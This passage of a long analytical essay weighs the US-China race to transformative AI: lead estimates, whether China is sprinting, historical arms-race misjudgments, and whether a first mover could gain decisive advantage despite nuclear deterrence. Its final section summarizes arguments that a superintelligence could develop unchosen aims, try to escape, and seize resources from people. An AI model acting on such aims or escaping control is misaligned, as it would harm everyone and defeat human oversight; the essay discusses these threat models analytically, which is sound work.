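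It is much harder to say which company will be first. Anthropic has the strongest evidence of acceleration, though no outsider has published a comparable study of its rivals. OpenAI says it is "making strong progress" towards an AI researcher by March 2028. Dario Amodei writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that recursive self-improvement is starting across the industry, and dates the change to roughly the summer of 2026.

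A small lead between companies could grow quickly. If one company doubled its pace for a year and a rival two months behind did not, the gap would grow to 14 months of ordinary progress. But American companies constantly hire one another's researchers and copy one another's methods, which has kept them close so far. Anthropic and OpenAI seem most likely to win, with Google not far behind, but a single model release could change their order.

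### What could overturn the forecast

The most straightforward way for China to win is for transformative AI to arrive late, which would give Chinese chip factories time to catch up. Even ten times Huawei's expected chip output for 2026 would be only 9 to 23 per cent of America's. The AI Futures Project thought China might make significant numbers of advanced chips by the early 2030s if the United States enforced its restrictions poorly, and by the late 2030s if it enforced them well.

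Chinese hardware is more competitive than its raw performance suggests. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* notes that Huawei's Ascend 910B had a third of the computing performance of Nvidia's H100 but also cost a third as much. China also has an advantage in energy, which JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) predicts will grow. But China's best developers still rely on American hardware. DeepSeek adapted V4 to run on Huawei chips, but US officials say the company trained it on smuggled Nvidia ones, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*.

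China could use its existing chips better by concentrating them in a state project. The AI Futures Project estimated that China had 15 per cent of the world's advanced AI chips in 2024 and the United States 75 per cent, but American companies divided theirs among many projects. If Beijing put 10 per cent of the world's compute into one national project while the largest American project had 15 to 20 per cent, the American project would have only 1.5 to 2 times as much compute. At IFP's rate, that would give it a lead of two to three months.

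Secrecy would make such a project more dangerous, since nobody could test its models. But the fear of a hidden Chinese advantage is much stronger than the evidence for one. Qian observes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that the fear persists even though evaluations have repeatedly placed Chinese models months behind. A secret project would also need chips from the same limited supply, which might leave fewer for the companies whose models everyone can see.

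A rival could erase the lead overnight by stealing the leader's model. It would still have less compute to run and improve that model, so the gap might reopen within months. Stealing a chatbot would gain the rival some time. The theft would matter more if it came after the leader had built a system that can do AI research, because the rival could then begin its own acceleration at almost the same time as the leader.

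A new method could also put China ahead if American companies couldn't copy it quickly. In IFP's estimate, being the follower already offsets two of America's four doublings, so a method that made Chinese training four times as efficient would close the remaining gap. DeepSeek and Moonshot have both made real advances in efficiency. But ChinaTalk argues that these advances spread to American companies too, and that companies with more compute can run more experiments and so should find more such methods. A lasting Chinese monopoly on a major breakthrough is possible, but nothing so far makes it likely.

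War over Taiwan would disrupt the supply of chips, because nearly all the most advanced ones are made there. The United States would keep its larger stock but lose most of its new supply. China would also lose supply, to the extent that Huawei still needed Taiwanese wafers. If transformative AI were only months away, existing stocks might determine who built it first. After several years without Taiwanese production, China's domestic factories would matter much more.

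All of these possibilities are likely enough to take seriously, but most would take time to happen, so an American company is the strong favourite if transformative AI arrives before about 2030. The forecast is much less certain after that.

### Criminals and terrorists arrive later

A small malicious group has almost no chance of being first. Alexander guessed that training GPT-6 would cost $25 billion to $75 billion. The AI Futures Project estimated that even DeepSeek, with the support of a large domestic industry, had barely 1 per cent of the world's advanced chips.

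Such a group can wait for someone else to build and release a capable model. Open-weight models have recently trailed closed ones by about four months on Epoch's index, and once a developer releases an open-weight model, nobody can recall it. Dagens PS's *Kinas AI-utvecklare knappar in* reports a warning from Britain's AI Security Institute that open models with strong hacking skills could help attackers find and exploit software flaws before organizations fix them.

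The four-month figure somewhat understates the delay for a group with few resources. Kimi K3 takes up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla's recommended setup uses at least 64 AI chips. On Artificial Analysis's index, the best open model that fits on a single server scored 10 points below the top, and the best that fits on a single chip scored 23 points below. The hardware requirements delay amateurs more than a well-funded criminal organization, which could rent what it needs.

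A country that speeds up AI development to beat a hostile government may also help criminals and terrorists get dangerous capabilities sooner. Suppose the leading developer is 24 months from a dangerous capability at the current pace, and open models acquire it four months later. Criminals then have it in 28 months. If the leader doubles its pace and open-weight developers stay four months behind, criminals have it in 16. Defenders still get four months between the first model with the capability and the first one that criminals can download, but they lose a year of preparation before that. The date would stay at 28 months only if open-weight developers gained nothing from the leader's faster progress.

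## Checking whether the rival is really racing

China's lag of several months doesn't show whether it is trying to arrive first. It could be racing and still be behind, or it could be staying close by spending little to follow the leader while its government cares more about factories than about superintelligence. The difference matters to anyone who cites a rival as a reason to speed up, because a country that speeds up against an opponent who isn't racing gives up time for safety and gains little.

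Governments have had to make the same judgement about atomic bombs, missiles and biological weapons. Sometimes they raced to beat a rival that had already stopped trying, and sometimes they failed to notice one that was making fast progress.

### The German bomb

German scientists were the first to split the uranium atom, and physicists who had fled Hitler feared that a German bomb would follow. One of them, Leo Szilard, had thought of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and kept the idea secret for six years. In August 1939 Szilard and Albert Einstein wrote to President Franklin Roosevelt to warn of such a bomb and urge American research. Roosevelt approved an atomic programme in October 1941. It became known as the Manhattan Project and took 0.4 per cent of American GDP in its most expensive year.

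Germany considered an effort similar to the Manhattan Project and decided against it in June 1942. *Are you really in a race?* (Belfield, 2022) gives three reasons. Albert Speer, the armaments minister, and the German physicists thought a bomb would take three or four years, too long to affect the war. Other weapons needed the materials and workers. And Werner Heisenberg, the project's leading scientist, could not guarantee that a bomb wouldn't ignite the atmosphere. The Manhattan Project achieved its first chain reaction six months later, so for most of its existence it had no serious German competitor.

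Scientists building the bomb at Los Alamos began to hear of this only in the autumn of 1944. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist there, learned from a British colleague that there was no German programme to deter, and he promptly resigned, the only scientist to do so. Officials threatened to deport him if he revealed his reasons, because they feared that others would follow.

Secrecy alone doesn't explain why the other scientists at Los Alamos stayed, because, as a reader of Belfield's essay points out, the information behind Rotblat's decision was available to them too. The original reason for the project had gone, but by then they had put years into it, and many had other reasons to finish it. Rotblat recalled in 1985 that some wanted to find out whether the bomb would work, some hoped it would save American lives in the war against Japan, and some feared for their careers.

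### The missile gap

The Soviet Union tested its first intercontinental missile in August 1957 and launched the satellite Sputnik in October. American missile tests in June and December failed. In November the Gaither Report, written for the White House, warned of a "missile gap". By the summer of 1958 the US Air Force and the CIA expected the Soviets to have several hundred intercontinental missiles by 1960 or 1961, perhaps by 1959, and thousands later in the decade. A force of that size could have destroyed most American bombers on the ground, leaving the United States unable to retaliate.

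Daniel Ellsberg, later famous for leaking the Pentagon Papers, was then a young analyst at the RAND Corporation, which advised the Air Force. He worked seventy-hour weeks on the problem and didn't join RAND's generous pension plan, because he doubted he would live to collect it.

According to Ellsberg, a new intelligence estimate in 1961 put the Soviet force at four missiles, all at one site, while the United States had about forty. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had been bluffing when he boasted of turning out missiles "like sausages". Ellsberg concluded that the Soviets were probably not planning conquest on Hitler's model. They could have built many more missiles in the years since their first test but did not, even though this was the only period in which a large force would have let them disarm the United States.

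Belfield notes that the United States kept building after the correction. Officials classified the new estimate above top secret, and they had already sidelined Army and Navy analysts who doubted the gap.

In both cases the fear began with real evidence of ability. Germany had excellent physicists, and the Soviet Union had tested a long-range missile first. The mistake was to assume from this that they had chosen to build as fast as they could.

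### Races that outsiders missed

Americans made the opposite mistake about the Soviet atomic bomb. One US estimate was that the Soviets would need a decade to build it, but they tested one on 29 August 1949, four years after Hiroshima. Belfield attributes their speed to extensive spying on the Manhattan Project. The estimate was wrong partly because it didn't account for how much a follower could take from the leader. A forecast of China's progress could be wrong for the same reason if someone stole a finished model.

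Biological weapons are a worse case. President Richard Nixon announced in November 1969 that the United States would give them up, and in 1972 the Soviet Union and other countries signed a treaty banning them. The Soviet Union then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. Western governments learned its full scale only after one of its senior scientists, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989.

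Soviet leaders were mistaken as well. According to Belfield, they believed that the United States was ahead in genetics and assumed that it would cheat on the treaty, so they didn't believe Nixon's announcement, which was true, and raced against an American programme that no longer existed. As the Soviet programme grew, more officials and institutes came to depend on it, and they had a strong interest in sustaining the fear.

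### What Belfield's cases can prove

Belfield uses the German bomb and the missile gap to warn people who work on AI. Intelligent, well-meaning people believed they were in a race for survival, and their work brought forward the atomic bomb by perhaps a decade and large missile forces by around five years. Belfield fears that AI researchers will one day believe a rival has more than a 10 per cent chance of reaching AGI first, and will back a sprint on the scale of the Manhattan Project, which he estimated would cost about $84 billion a year. If the rival isn't racing, the sprint will mainly bring forward a technology that nobody yet knows how to make safe.

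He therefore wants people to be "highly confident" that a rival is sprinting before they support a sprint of their own. He also tells them to be suspicious when officials demand secrecy, and reminds scientists that governments can't sprint without them.

The estimates of a decade and five years are speculative. They depend on the United States having had little reason to build these weapons apart from the scientists' fears, but a government fighting a world war might have found others.

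One reader objected that Belfield was judging with hindsight. In 1939 nobody could rule out a German bomb, and a Nazi monopoly would have been so terrible that even a modest chance of one justified the project. Belfield largely agrees, and calls the scientists "arguably right" given what they knew at the time. This leaves a narrower argument, harder to answer, that accurate intelligence in 1942 or 1943 might have changed the decision to continue, and that by late 1944 those in charge had such intelligence and continued anyway.

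The demand for high confidence that the rival is racing is the weakest part of the argument. If a rival hides its work well, that confidence may come years too late, as it did with Soviet biological weapons. A government that starts on weaker evidence can decide in advance what evidence would make it stop, and keep looking for that evidence. The Manhattan Project had no such rule, so Joseph Rotblat had to decide for himself to leave when he learned that Germany had abandoned its bomb program.

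Another reader complained that Belfield's two main cases both support his conclusion, and that he mentions contrary cases only briefly. Belfield replied that he was telling a cautionary tale, not trying to show which mistake is more common. The essay succeeds as a cautionary tale, because two cases are enough to show that brilliant people with access to secret intelligence can be wrong about a race for years.

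Famous mistakes can't show how often governments overestimate a rival. In the "bomber gap" of the 1950s, for example, the United States built more than 2,500 bombers partly to match a Soviet fleet that its analysts had greatly overestimated, but that case is on the list because the analysts were wrong. To estimate how common such mistakes are, a historian would have to list every occasion on which a government feared a rival's weapons programme, including the many on which it was right.

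There is still reason to expect exaggeration, because armed forces and weapons makers get more money when the enemy looks stronger. Rendall and colleagues see a similar incentive in AI, since much of the talk of a Chinese race comes from technology companies that know more than the public and would profit from competitive policies. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who regards the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence as "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". But a company can also profit from a true claim, so this one has to be checked against evidence from China.

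### What China is trying to do

Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee in April that the goal of Chinese policymakers "is not to achieve AGI". They want to use AI throughout the economy, in manufacturing, health care, education and government services. Chan said Chinese companies are racing mainly to make models cheaper, get people to use them and put them into robots and vehicles.

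China's government has domestic reasons for these priorities. VandeHei (2026), in *Inside China's mind on AI*, reports that Beijing aims to bring AI into 90 per cent of the economy by 2030. The population has shrunk for four years running and is ageing fast, so China will need machines to do work it lacks the people to do.

Efficiency is weaker evidence than adoption. Chinese developers design models that use only part of their network for each piece of text, and store the models' numbers less precisely to save memory. Chan explains that they do this largely because chips and capital are scarce. A company short of chips would do the same whether it was racing to superintelligence or selling a cheap chatbot.

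In October 2026, Rendall and colleagues also concluded that China does not yet appear to be racing to superintelligence. It isn't obviously talking or acting "in public" as if it were, and they see less secrecy and less control of technology than in the nuclear arms race. They add that Washington, which has repeatedly loosened its chip export controls, hasn't consistently behaved like a racer either. The qualification "in public" matters because the Soviet biological programme would have passed the same test.

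Official language is hard to interpret. In 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership, called for the development of *tongyong rengong zhineng*. This is the usual translation of AGI, but a sceptic in ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question* argues that it can also have the more mundane meaning of "general-purpose AI". The Five-Year Plan of March 2026 uses the phrase again and calls for exploring paths towards it. In *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, Qian thinks the mundane reading has become difficult to defend because the plan treats general-purpose models separately.

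But exploring AGI falls far short of racing to build it, and the plan's executive summary doesn't mention AGI. Qian calls Beijing "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled", meaning interested but not convinced that AGI will change everything. The plan also has many other priorities. Kumari's *Beyond AI* lists quantum technology, nuclear fusion, 6G and brain-computer interfaces among the industries the plan promotes.

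Some Chinese companies are more ambitious than their government. Alibaba publicly adopted superintelligence as a goal in 2025. Its chief executive, Wu Yongming, laid out a roadmap in which AI first gets access to the physical world, because human writing can teach it only what people have already expressed. It then repeatedly improves its own data, training systems and design until it surpasses what it was taught.

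Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment was unimpressed, saying in NBC News' *China is starting to talk about AI superintelligence* (2025), "In reality, they're selling cloud services." Alibaba does gain if customers believe that the future needs enormous data centres. But American companies gain from the same belief, and few people take that as evidence that they aren't trying to build superintelligence.

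The evidence that Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, is racing is harder to dismiss. In July 2026 its founder, Tang Jie, told staff in an internal memo that the company would put AGI ahead of short-term commercial gains. The Standard's *Zhipu AI pivots to AGI with "Touch High Plan"* quotes the memo: "Anything short of the summit is failure." Two months later, Zhipu said about 60 per cent of the net proceeds of a $5 billion fundraising would support its next models and a "fully self-training system", according to CNA's *Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve*. Such a memo can also impress investors, but Zhipu plans to spend up to $3 billion on this work.

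The same CNA article describes a paper by researchers from ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory on how to reach recursive self-improvement. The paper sets out five stages. In the first, an AI carries out improvements that people have designed. It then chooses how to upgrade itself, and later decides what new information it needs. By the last stage, it is refining the methods of improvement themselves. The researchers give no timetable and think the path is much clearer for software than for robotics.

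Other laboratories may be doing similar work without calling it recursive self-improvement. Qian cites the state-backed Shanghai Innovation Institute, which reported a system that fed records of its own tool use back into training and discovered more than 100 new neural-network designs in two days. MiniMax said in February 2026 that AI was writing 80 per cent of its new code. Neither used the term. A company can automate its programmers' work without believing in an intelligence explosion, so the absence of such talk is weak evidence that it isn't doing this work.

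The Wire China similarly calls it a misconception that Beijing's interest in deployment means China doesn't take AGI seriously. But in a later essay, Qian warns that Americans often mistake the ambitions in Chinese policy documents for achievements.

The most revealing recent evidence is Beijing's reaction when an American company moved ahead. After Anthropic announced Mythos, which can find security flaws automatically, the Chinese government was alarmed and pushed Chinese companies to match it, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried in Mint, *China also thinks AI could kill us* (2026). In August, Zhipu said it had matched Mythos. When Dario Amodei called for a slowdown in September, China's foreign ministry dismissed such appeals as "fearmongering" meant to hold back a rival.

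Chinese leaders acknowledge the danger. Xi Jinping said in July that AI must always remain under human control, and Mint reports that Tang promised billions of dollars for safety, including research into how models reach their decisions. On 16 November *Qiushi*, the Party's theoretical journal, warned that an intelligence explosion could produce AI that threatens human survival. In *Trump on superintelligence*, jacquesthibs (2026) notes that the journal did not call for slowing down, and has the impression that Chinese companies increasingly believe in AGI but not yet in superintelligence.

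Chan's description of the government still looks broadly right, but it understates what the leading companies are now attempting. They are racing to match the most advanced American AI, and at least one has made self-improving AI its main goal. The state wants them to catch up, but there is no good public evidence that it has ordered a rush to build superintelligence first.

A government can choose not to race and still refuse to stop developing AI. If the United States slowed down, China would probably continue at its present pace, and its companies would keep trying to match what American models could already do.

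### Signs of a sprint

A sign is useful only to the extent that it would be more likely in a sprint than without one. This can be put as a rule:

odds afterwards = odds before × (chance of the sign in a sprint ÷ chance of the sign without one)

Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that Beijing is running a secret sprint. (The numbers here are invented.) If the chance of official praise for AGI is 90 per cent in a sprint and 70 per cent otherwise, hearing it raises the estimate only to about 36 per cent. If the chance of a hidden national computing centre big enough to train a frontier model is 80 per cent in a sprint and 10 per cent otherwise, finding one raises the estimate to about 77 per cent. The best signs are therefore expensive and hard to explain without a sprint.

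Four kinds of evidence are worth watching:

- Concentrated compute. A government in a sprint would take chips from many companies and give them to one project. China's industry ministry plans to raise the country's AI computing capacity from 2,180 exaflops (a measure of processing speed) in June 2026 to 9,800 by 2030, with clusters of up to 100,000 chips, according to Exame's *China quer quadruplicar capacidade de computação para IA até 2030* (2026). That sounds like a crash programme, but it works out at growth of about 40 per cent a year, and capacity had grown by 177 per cent in the year to June. American companies already use hundreds of thousands of AI chips in their data centres. A much stronger sign would be Alibaba or ByteDance suddenly losing chips that had been serving customers.

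- Secrecy. Leading researchers would stop publishing, and companies would stop releasing their best models. Most Chinese developers still release theirs. However, the government has restricted foreign travel by top AI staff at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek since earlier this year. By September some executives' spouses and children also needed approval, even for short trips, according to The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026). Beijing has long treated nuclear scientists this way, which weakens the claim by Rendall and colleagues that the secrecy of the nuclear race is missing. But officials were also worried about losing technology and talent to American companies after Meta bought the Chinese-founded start-up Manus, so the restrictions may be defensive.

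- State direction. Officials would set a technical goal, appoint someone to run the project and move researchers into it. China already does something like this for chips. Chan calls the effort "Manhattan Project-like", with Huawei coordinating a network of factories and equipment makers. More chips would help a future sprint, but American export controls are what pushed this programme into high gear, and China would want it even if AGI were impossible. Nothing comparable is visible for AI models. An earlier state "megaproject" in AI spent only $300 million, spread over dozens of small research projects, according to the sceptic in ChinaTalk. Beijing also made DeepSeek get permission to buy Nvidia's H200 chips this year. A government determined to reach superintelligence first would be unlikely to make its best developers wait for hardware.

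- Spending beyond commercial return. Large budgets prove little by themselves. Chan reports that four American companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026, more than seven times Belfield's figure for a sprint, and they expect customers to pay for it. Alibaba planned about $53 billion over three years. The Chinese state's figures are larger but vaguer. Its plan includes 3.8 trillion yuan, or $534 billion, for information infrastructure between 2026 and 2030. That is roughly half a per cent of the country's annual output, a bigger share than the Manhattan Project took at its peak, but it also pays for networks and ordinary data centres. State-guided funds put more than $184 billion into AI companies between 2000 and 2023, according to New York Times reporting summarized in Enikos' *Σι Τζινπίνγκ*, or less than $8 billion a year. The clearest sign would be the state paying for one enormous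 training run after another, with no product to sell at the end.

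## Working out what the first to arrive would gain

Racing to superintelligence makes sense, for China or anyone else, only if getting there first brings lasting power. The most the winner could gain is what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, enough to dominate the world. In *Superintelligence* he argues that whether the leading project gains this advantage depends mainly on how far ahead it is and how long AI takes to go from human level to superintelligence.

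### How long past leads lasted

To judge how far ahead a leader is likely to be, Bostrom looked at six technologies that the United States and the Soviet Union both considered strategically important.

| Technology | First | Second | Gap | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | United States, 1945 | Soviet Union, 1949 | 49 months | Britain, 1952 |
| Hydrogen bomb | United States, 1952 | Soviet Union, 1955 | 36 months | Britain, 1957 |
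| Satellite launch | Soviet Union, 1957 | United States, 1958 | 4 months | France, 1965 |
| Human spaceflight | Soviet Union, 1961 | United States, 1961 | 1 month | China, 2003 |
| Intercontinental missile in service | United States, 1959 | Soviet Union, 1960 | 4 months | Britain, 1968 |
| Missile with several separately aimed warheads | United States, 1970 | Soviet Union, 1975 | 60 months | Britain, 1979 |

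The median gap is 20 months, and none of these leads gave anyone control of the world. The rival superpower always caught up within five years, often with help from spies and published research, while the third country took between five and 42 years. China's present lag in AI would be one of the shorter gaps in the table.

### Why a fast takeoff would change this

Bostrom calls the passage from human-level AI to superintelligence the takeoff. If it took days or weeks, a leader a few months ahead would finish before anyone else began. If it took decades, several projects would go through it together and none would get far ahead.

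If the takeoff lasts about a year, the first project may or may not gain a decisive lead. In Bostrom's example, the leader starts six months before its rival. For the first nine months, people still do most of the work of improving the AI. Then the AI takes over that work, and three months later, in month 12, it is strongly superintelligent. The rival begins its own period of rapid progress only in month 15 and reaches the same level in month 18, unless the leader stops it.

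The same effect can be put as a multiplication:

lead in ordinary progress = lead in calendar time × speed of research

A six-month lead at ten times the normal research speed equals five years of ordinary progress, provided the rival stays six months behind while both sides speed up.

Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argues that a lead of 30 years of ordinary progress would be enough to take over the world. He thinks that several times in the past three centuries the strongest country could have conquered the world of 30 years earlier. The best fleets of 1850, for example, were obsolete by 1860. If progress ran 10 to 100 times faster than in the Industrial Revolution, a lead of four months to three years would equal those 30 years. He puts the chance that a single project could take over in such a world at 30 per cent or more.

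His essay also equates a six-month lead with 15 to 150 years of Industrial Revolution progress, but his own multipliers give only 5 to 50. Six months would equal 30 years of progress only if research ran 60 times faster. At the AI Futures Project's estimate of 25 times, six months would equal about 12 years.

One objection is that a project would have to invent more than the rest of the world combined to get so far ahead. Kokotajlo answers with a simple model in which every project can use all public discoveries plus its own secret ones. The project with the most secrets is ahead of every other project, even if its rivals together discover far more. He expects secrets to leak only slightly faster than they do now, because the people and institutions that leak them would be much the same. If a secret still took six months to reach a rival, the leader would discover far more in the meantime.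 He isn't very confident of this, and notes that England tried and failed to keep its early industrial machinery secret.

### The American nuclear monopoly

Five years of ordinary progress is slightly more than the lead the United States had with the atomic bomb. The Soviet Union cut the land routes to the Western-held parts of Berlin on 24 June 1948, while the United States was still the only country with the bomb.

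America's nuclear monopoly was weaker than it sounds. According to the book chapter *The Soviet Union versus the United States*, the American stockpile was 2 warheads in 1945, 9 in 1946, 13 in 1947, 50 in 1948 and 170 in 1949. Until mid-1948 only 30 to 35 bombers could carry these weapons, and the bombers needed foreign bases to reach Soviet targets. It took 39 people nearly two days to assemble one bomb. When General Curtis LeMay took over the bomber force in late 1948 and ordered a simulated attack, no crew hit the target. Crews typically missed by almost two miles, too far for a Hiroshima-sized bomb to be effective.

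American planners thought the Red Army could overrun continental Europe in two to six months. They expected to retreat, bomb the Soviet Union slowly and then raise a large army, because the bombs alone would not win the war.

Bostrom names the philosopher Bertrand Russell and the mathematician John von Neumann among the prominent people who advocated launching or threatening a first strike while the American nuclear monopoly lasted. In 1946, President Harry Truman's government instead proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put nuclear technology under an international agency. Stalin rejected it because the Soviet Union could easily have been outvoted.

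The chapter argues that fear of the bomb did make Soviet leaders cautious. They dropped their request for an occupation zone in Japan, withdrew from Iran in 1946 and accepted defeat over Berlin rather than escalate. Little direct evidence survives of what they were thinking during the Berlin crisis, so the argument rests mostly on their behaviour. If it is right, a four-year lead in the most powerful weapon yet built made the main rival more restrained, but did not make it obey or stop it from building its own bomb.

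This precedent is only partly reassuring. Bostrom points out that conquest in the 1940s would have meant killing an almost unthinkable number of people. A country that could disarm everyone else without casualties would be much more tempted to try it.

### From a better model to dominance

To gain military dominance from a better model, whoever leads the race has to turn the model into scientific discoveries, the discoveries into weapon designs, and the designs into forces that can defeat a rival. Someone also has to be willing to use those forces. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, complains that Dario Amodei's warning about Chinese military domination skips most of these steps.

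The research step depends on whether AI keeps getting better at improving itself. If capability doubles every *d* months, a project that is *L* months ahead is 2^(*L*/*d*) times as capable as its rival. A six-month lead makes it 1.4 times as capable if capability doubles every year, and 64 times if it doubles every month. If progress slows, the ratio shrinks towards one. In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, the law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) expect progress to slow, because diminishing returns are normal in technology and because hardware and electricity will eventually limit growth.

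Weapon design has limits that intelligence can't remove. In the Perry World House and RAND volume, Fearon points out that no AI could predict the direction of an attack if a general chose it by tossing a coin in private. A country also can't rehearse a surprise attack on another country's entire nuclear force, so even an excellent plan would depend on simulations that nobody could check against reality.

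Production is probably the slowest step. Weapons need minerals, factories, energy and trained engineers. Bauschard notes that China might be ahead in robotics and the use of AI in factories even if America had the better model. If the leader made five years' worth of discoveries in six months, it would still have five years' worth of things to build. Unless construction sped up as much as research, the rival would have time to see the new weapons coming, improve its own AI and prepare a defence.

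Hacking would avoid much of this delay, which is why so many accounts of sudden victory include it. Fearon replies that countries can isolate their nuclear systems from outside networks more strictly than they do now. An attack that got through would probably disable those systems only temporarily, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government.

### Whether AI could cancel nuclear deterrence

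Nuclear weapons let a country destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has 7 per cent of America's population and a tiny economy, but Fearon considers it quite secure against invasion. He compares conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side wins, and a nuclear crisis to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting more risk. A weaker country can outbid a stronger one if it cares more about what is at stake, and few things matter more to a government than its survival. Fearon concludes that an AI-equipped winner could not safely conquer a nuclear power unless it could destroy all that country's nuclear weapons first or stop nearly all of them in flight.

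Destroying every launcher in a nuclear arsenal is very hard because every strike must succeed. If an attacker must hit 100 launchers and has an independent 99 per cent chance of hitting each, the chance of hitting them all is 0.99^100, or about 37 per cent. To have a 99 per cent chance of hitting them all, the attacker would need a 99.99 per cent chance with each. Even a strike that destroyed 95 per cent of a Russian or Chinese arsenal would leave enough weapons to do unacceptable damage, according to *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won’t end nuclear deterrence*.

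Missile defence could stop the missiles that survive a first strike, and Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, thinks AI might make it affordable by the mid-2030s. In his scenario, radar satellites detect the wakes of submarines, laser satellites find those within 200 metres of the surface, and underwater drones follow them. The radar satellites also track mobile launchers on land. Precise, low-yield warheads then destroy the weapons, and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit stop any missiles the rival still manages to launch. Pimpale estimates that such a strike might kill tens of thousands of people instead of millions, which would weaken the moral taboo against it.

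Pimpale's argument depends on cost. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the side building missiles wins. He imagines AI cutting the interceptor's price a hundredfold, to $100,000, but forecasts only a tenfold cut, to $1 million, which would leave the two sides even.

A tenfold reduction may also be optimistic. Pimpale cites the accounts of two rocket companies, in which research and development take 28 to 48 per cent of spending and administration takes 21 to 22 per cent. If AI did all of that work for nothing, 31 to 51 per cent of the cost would remain, so the total would fall only two- or threefold. A tenfold reduction would require cutting the remaining costs by 70 to 80 per cent. Pimpale reasonably replies that part of those costs is office work too, and that some expensive components contain cheap materials. But a rich country might not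 need such savings if it could outspend its rival.

The defender has cheaper options than matching every interceptor. Fearon suggests decoys, missiles that change course unpredictably, and bombs smuggled into the attacker's cities in advance. He also passes on a colleague's idea that China could keep missile submarines in Lake Qinghai, where no enemy ship could hunt them. Some of these measures would make accidents or nuclear terrorism more likely, but they would preserve the threat of retaliation.

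If the lead lasts only months, Fearon has the better argument. Pimpale's system would take years to build, in orbit and in plain sight, so it would require a large AI lead throughout. A winner might gain much more over countries without nuclear weapons. Fearon gives the example of Azerbaijan, whose early and skilled use of drones helped it conquer Nagorno-Karabakh, and expects AI to allow similar gains. Those gains would be a serious military advantage but would fall well short of control over China or the United States.

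### Whether there is a finish line

Most inventions have not given one country lasting power. Scott Alexander's *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, published on Astral Codex Ten, uses electricity as an example. Thomas Edison got rich from it, but the balance of power didn't change, and every developed country now has it. Alexander says much the same of cars and computers. Nuclear weapons were different because a country either had them or did not, whereas a country without stealth bombers just had slightly worse planes. He thinks AI is more like the stealth bomber unless it suddenly improves itself beyond all rivals. In his view, being first would matter most in that case, but if the improvement happened overnight, nobody would have time to check the AI, and the winner would probably lose control of it.

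This is a good reply to anyone who calls AI an ordinary technology and also says America must win at any cost. It is a weaker reply to Bostrom's scenario of a year-long takeoff, which might be fast enough to make a six-month lead valuable but slow enough to leave some time for safety work.

Arbel and Tokson go further and argue that the race has no finish line. They expect military AI to keep improving, and what one side learns to reach the other soon after. OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, in September 2024. The company said little about its methods, but the release showed rivals that the approach worked, and DeepSeek had a comparable model four months later. Arbel and Tokson don't expect a lasting economic victory either, since customers can easily switch between AI models.

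Some technological leads have lasted for decades, including those in stealth aircraft and in the machines that print the most advanced chips. These leads depended on factories, capital and practical know-how that outsiders couldn't copy from a paper. A country might therefore make a brief lead in AI last longer by using it to build industries that are harder to copy. It could also keep its best models secret, so that rivals couldn't learn from a release which methods work.

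Recursive self-improvement could in practice create a finish line, the point at which the leader could stop anyone else from catching up. Arbel and Tokson say the only lasting way to win would be to conquer a rival, wreck its ability to do AI research or frighten it into permanent submission. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* describes how a leader might reach that point after automated research has widened its lead, by interfering with its rivals' AI projects while building up its own economy, industry and armed forces. The leader would have to attack or coerce its rivals before they caught up, but it would not need to stay ahead for ever by research alone.

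In *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern asks what America would do with its lead if it got AGI a year before China and China then started a crash programme. America could hack Chinese laboratories, bomb them, share the technology, or enjoy rapid economic growth until the Chinese systems arrive. Gwern doesn't accept "ask the AGI" as an answer, since the AGI might only recommend a plan that people had already refused to carry out.

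Aschenbrenner would use the lead to offer China a deal. Kokotajlo suggests that a responsible winner could help the United Nations enforce a ban on unauthorized AGI projects. Both proposals work only if the winner can impose serious consequences for refusal, and a nuclear-armed rival could still refuse, as Stalin refused the Baruch Plan.

Gwern also asks who the "you" that wins the race would be. A company that raced in order to use its lead responsibly might not get to decide how to use it. Bostrom expects governments to nationalize any project they believe is close to a takeoff. In the online discussion recorded in *Superintelligence 7* (KatjaGrace 2014), the AI researcher Paul Christiano similarly argued that a firm that came to dominate the economy would be more likely to have its assets seized by force than to seize everyone else's.

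## Judging how much worse a hostile winner would be

Treasury Secretary Bessent has said it matters whether "the good guys or the bad guys have this." This assumes that the winner could control its AI, which is a separate question from what the winner would do with that control.

### When nobody is in control

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that a superintelligence built with today's methods would not obey anyone. *Will AI Kill Us All?* (Bateman and Soares, 2025) explains the argument in an interview for a foreign-policy audience. Training can leave a model with aims that nobody chose. Almost any aim is easier to achieve with more resources, so a superintelligence pursuing its own aims would compete with people for resources, much as builders destroy an ants' nest when they put up a skyscraper.

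Soares adds that developers can learn from weak systems whose attempts to escape fail, but would get only one chance with a system able to take over the world's resources, because failure would leave nobody in a position to try again. If he is right, it makes no difference which country owns the data centre, and China and the United States share an interest in not being the first to lose control.

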